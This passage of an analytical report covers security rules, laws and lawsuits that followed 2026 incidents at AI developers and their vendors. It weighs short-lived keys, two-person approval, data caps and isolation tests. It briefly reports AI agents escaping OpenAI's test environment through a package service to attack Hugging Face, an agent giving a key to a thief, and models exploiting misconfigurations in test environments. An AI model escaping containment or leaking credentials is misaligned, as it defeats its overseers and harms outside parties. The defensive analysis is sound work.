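The rules also restrict the model much more than the people who operate it. They don't specify who may hold an account or when an account must be closed, so it isn't clear they would have stopped the contractor in the Mythos Preview case. Anthropic announced no inspections of its partners and no penalties for breaking the rules.

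Anthropic had already invested heavily in securing its own systems. In early April it made security a company-wide priority, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data. But it concedes that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

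In the same post, Anthropic argues that its internal security didn't contribute to the July incidents because they happened in a vendor's environment. They did happen there, but Anthropic decided how closely to supervise its vendors' environments, and that decision was part of its own security.

OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its own research systems in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward.

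OpenAI has also promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. A shared standard would be particularly useful for vendors such as Irregular, which works for at least four developers and would find one set of rules easier to follow than four separate ones.

Google DeepMind tied its security goals to RAND's levels in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Models with more dangerous abilities were to get higher levels of protection, from level 2 to level 4. Taken literally, level 3 would include RAND's requirement that vendors match the developer's security. But Google DeepMind's stated aim was to prevent theft of the weights, so it is unclear how much the framework requires of a vendor that holds only customer records or scoring guides.

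### What the law adds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories commit to background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights. They also commit to outside security reviews and to reporting a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

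California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, but they can choose the measures. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law's reporting duty is narrower than the European one. Developers have to report stolen weights as such only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign government might not qualify.

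Both sets of rules put the duties on the developer, which has to pass them on to vendors by contract. Because both focus on model weights, a developer could comply fully and still have customers' names leak through an analytics firm, although privacy law would apply to that leak.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet the Californian and European requirements. It accompanies the older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). How firm a promise is depends on which document contains it. SB 53 makes a developer's published framework enforceable, which is a strength, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

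### How the main measures work and what they cost

**Short-lived keys.** A program proves its identity to a central service and receives a key that works for perhaps an hour and for one model, so it doesn't need to store a permanent key. If a one-hour key leaks at a random moment and a thief tries it 17 minutes later, the average delay in Entro's experiment, there is a 28% chance that it has already expired. Otherwise it will work for another 21 or 22 minutes on average. The thief who stole METR's key spent about $20 a minute, so the loss in that time would be around $430 instead of $600,000.

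Short-lived keys make every program depend on the central service that issues them, so work stops if that service fails. A test that runs for 34 hours has to renew its key more than 30 times. Short-lived keys also give little protection against an intruder who controls the machine that requests them.

Keeping the key outside the test environment deals with part of that problem. The model sends its request to a small relay program, which adds the key and passes the request on. The thief in the METR case got a key by asking an agent for it, which wouldn't have worked if the agent had never had the key. An intruder could still send requests through the relay, but only while they had access to the environment.

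RAND requires hardware login keys for sensitive actions from level 2 upward. When people lose their keys, someone has to let them in another way, and RAND warns that these alternatives are often neglected and less secure. If each of Mercor's 30,000 contractors lost a key once in five years, staff would have to handle about 16 replacements a day, and an impostor could try to pose as any of those contractors. RAND forbids recovery altogether at level 5, which is safe but can permanently lock people out of their own data if they lose a key.

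**Two-person approval** requires a second person to accept a proposed change before it takes effect. For a link like Microsoft's, that person might have asked why a download needed full control of the account. RAND insists that nobody should be able to skip this step, even in a hurry. At level 4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the delay, an intruder who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

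Waiting a day would be very disruptive for a product like Claude Code, which was releasing about one version a day, but much less so for a small piece of code that rarely changes. Reviewers also get used to approving things. When Anthropic's automatic checks flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Someone at Microsoft did the same with a warning about the sharing link.

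Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing connections by default, so staff must find and approve every connection that a program legitimately needs. Each approved connection is still a possible way out. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through a service that supplied software packages.

A developer can also cap the amount of data that leaves. RAND suggests allowing each of up to 50 researchers one gigabyte a month from the machines that hold the weights. If all 50 conspired to steal a two-terabyte model, they would need

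2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 months

Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut this time to 10 months, and the model would probably still work well. RAND therefore advises developers to set the cap far below what the file size suggests. Its experts disagreed heatedly about such caps, with some considering them extremely useful and nearly painless and others thinking them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both could be right about different teams, because a researcher who only needs a model's answers uses little data, while one who studies its internal values may need a great deal.

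Testers can check an environment's isolation before use by trying to open a public website from inside it, which takes seconds. Anthropic also wants them to have the model itself search for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment. A thorough search could take up much of the two or three days Irregular typically has for a whole set of tests.

One check at the start may not be enough. An expert told RAND that secret government networks, many of which have automatic tests for leaks, had about 300 unintended connections a year. At that rate, there would be about one on average during a 34-hour run. At level 4, RAND therefore recommends a program that keeps trying to contact the internet from inside the network and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Anthropic's search found that models had used various misconfigurations in its internal test environments,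 though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

To remove a vendor's access quickly, a developer needs a current list of every account, key and connection that the vendor holds, and someone with the authority to cancel them all at once. RAND recommends keeping such a list and regularly removing permissions that nobody needs. Cancelling access may also stop a service that customers are using. A developer can limit the disruption by practising the removal and having a substitute ready, but a second vendor costs money and is another company to trust with data.

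Removing access quickly would have disabled the Northgate contractor's key in March and could have limited the damage at Uber. This seems to be the least well specified of these measures publicly. Anthropic's August rules, for example, set no deadline for removing a tester's access when a project ends.

### Does tighter access hamper outside testing?

Hurel and colleagues found that evaluators already get less access than they say they need, and each of these measures could reduce it further. A test without internet access may underestimate a model that would have it in real use. Researchers who study a model's internal workings are affected most. RAND acknowledges that much of the popular software for this work needs access to the full weights, which its level 3 rules would forbid.

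Under Anthropic's rules, an evaluator that wants internet access must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. This is reasonable after what happened, but it gives Anthropic a say in how others test its models, which could limit evaluators' independence. A small evaluator may also lack the staff to watch thousands of runs as they happen.

RAND describes several ways for evaluators to examine a model without having a copy of it. The developer can offer a few approved functions, such as one that accepts input values and returns the results from the model's final layer. It can let evaluators run any code but cap the output. Or it can give them full access on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. The isolated room allows the deepest study, but it is expensive and evaluators have to travel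 to it.

Outside testing also improves security, so restricting it too much would be self-defeating. Anthropic says American and British government testers "materially improved the security of our systems", and that such partnerships work best when the technical teams cooperate closely. Anthropic has an interest in appearing open to scrutiny, but the value of outside testing is well supported, since outsiders also found the open DeepSeek database, Microsoft's link and the bug in METR's website.

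Expiring keys, separate accounts and a quick isolation test barely limit an evaluator's work, and separating its keys made METR safer. Bans on internet access and on direct work with the weights are much more limiting. It would help if developers who impose these bans published their reasons for refusing a request and followed the same limits in their own tests. Anthropic says it follows its August rules internally.

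### Who bears the loss

When a vendor loses data, the people affected may sue both companies. Jon Woodard, a Californian user, sued OpenAI and Mixpanel in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). He claimed that both failed in their duty to protect users' information, and asked for damages and better security. Suing both fits Varian's analysis, in which each party needs a reason to guard its own copy. But a leaked email address is hard to put a price on, so even a successful claim might cost the companies little.

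California's suit against OpenAI is much broader. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community as a whole. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

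OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It also cited its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. The first argument is partly convincing, given what Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed, but it may be that all of the developers should have prevented the problem.

Much may depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, so the company could hardly have foreseen that particular route, but it could have foreseen that a model with orders to hack would look for one. The most useful evidence will be records from before July, such as those showing what OpenAI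 did after one of its teams saw agents communicating in May.

To apply Varian's negligence rule, a court also needs some idea of what reasonable care is. Published measures such as RAND's help, even though they are voluntary. A judge could ask whether OpenAI tested its isolation, limited its connections and monitored its agents, and compare the answers with what experts had recommended two years earlier.

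Other states may follow. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August over what his office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

If California wins, OpenAI will bear more of the cost of weak security, and other developers will have a stronger reason to check their test environments. The suit wouldn't settle how developers and vendors should share losses, because the agents escaped from OpenAI's own environment. The remedies Boone describes also wouldn't compensate Hugging Face, which might have to bring its own claim to recover its losses from the attack.
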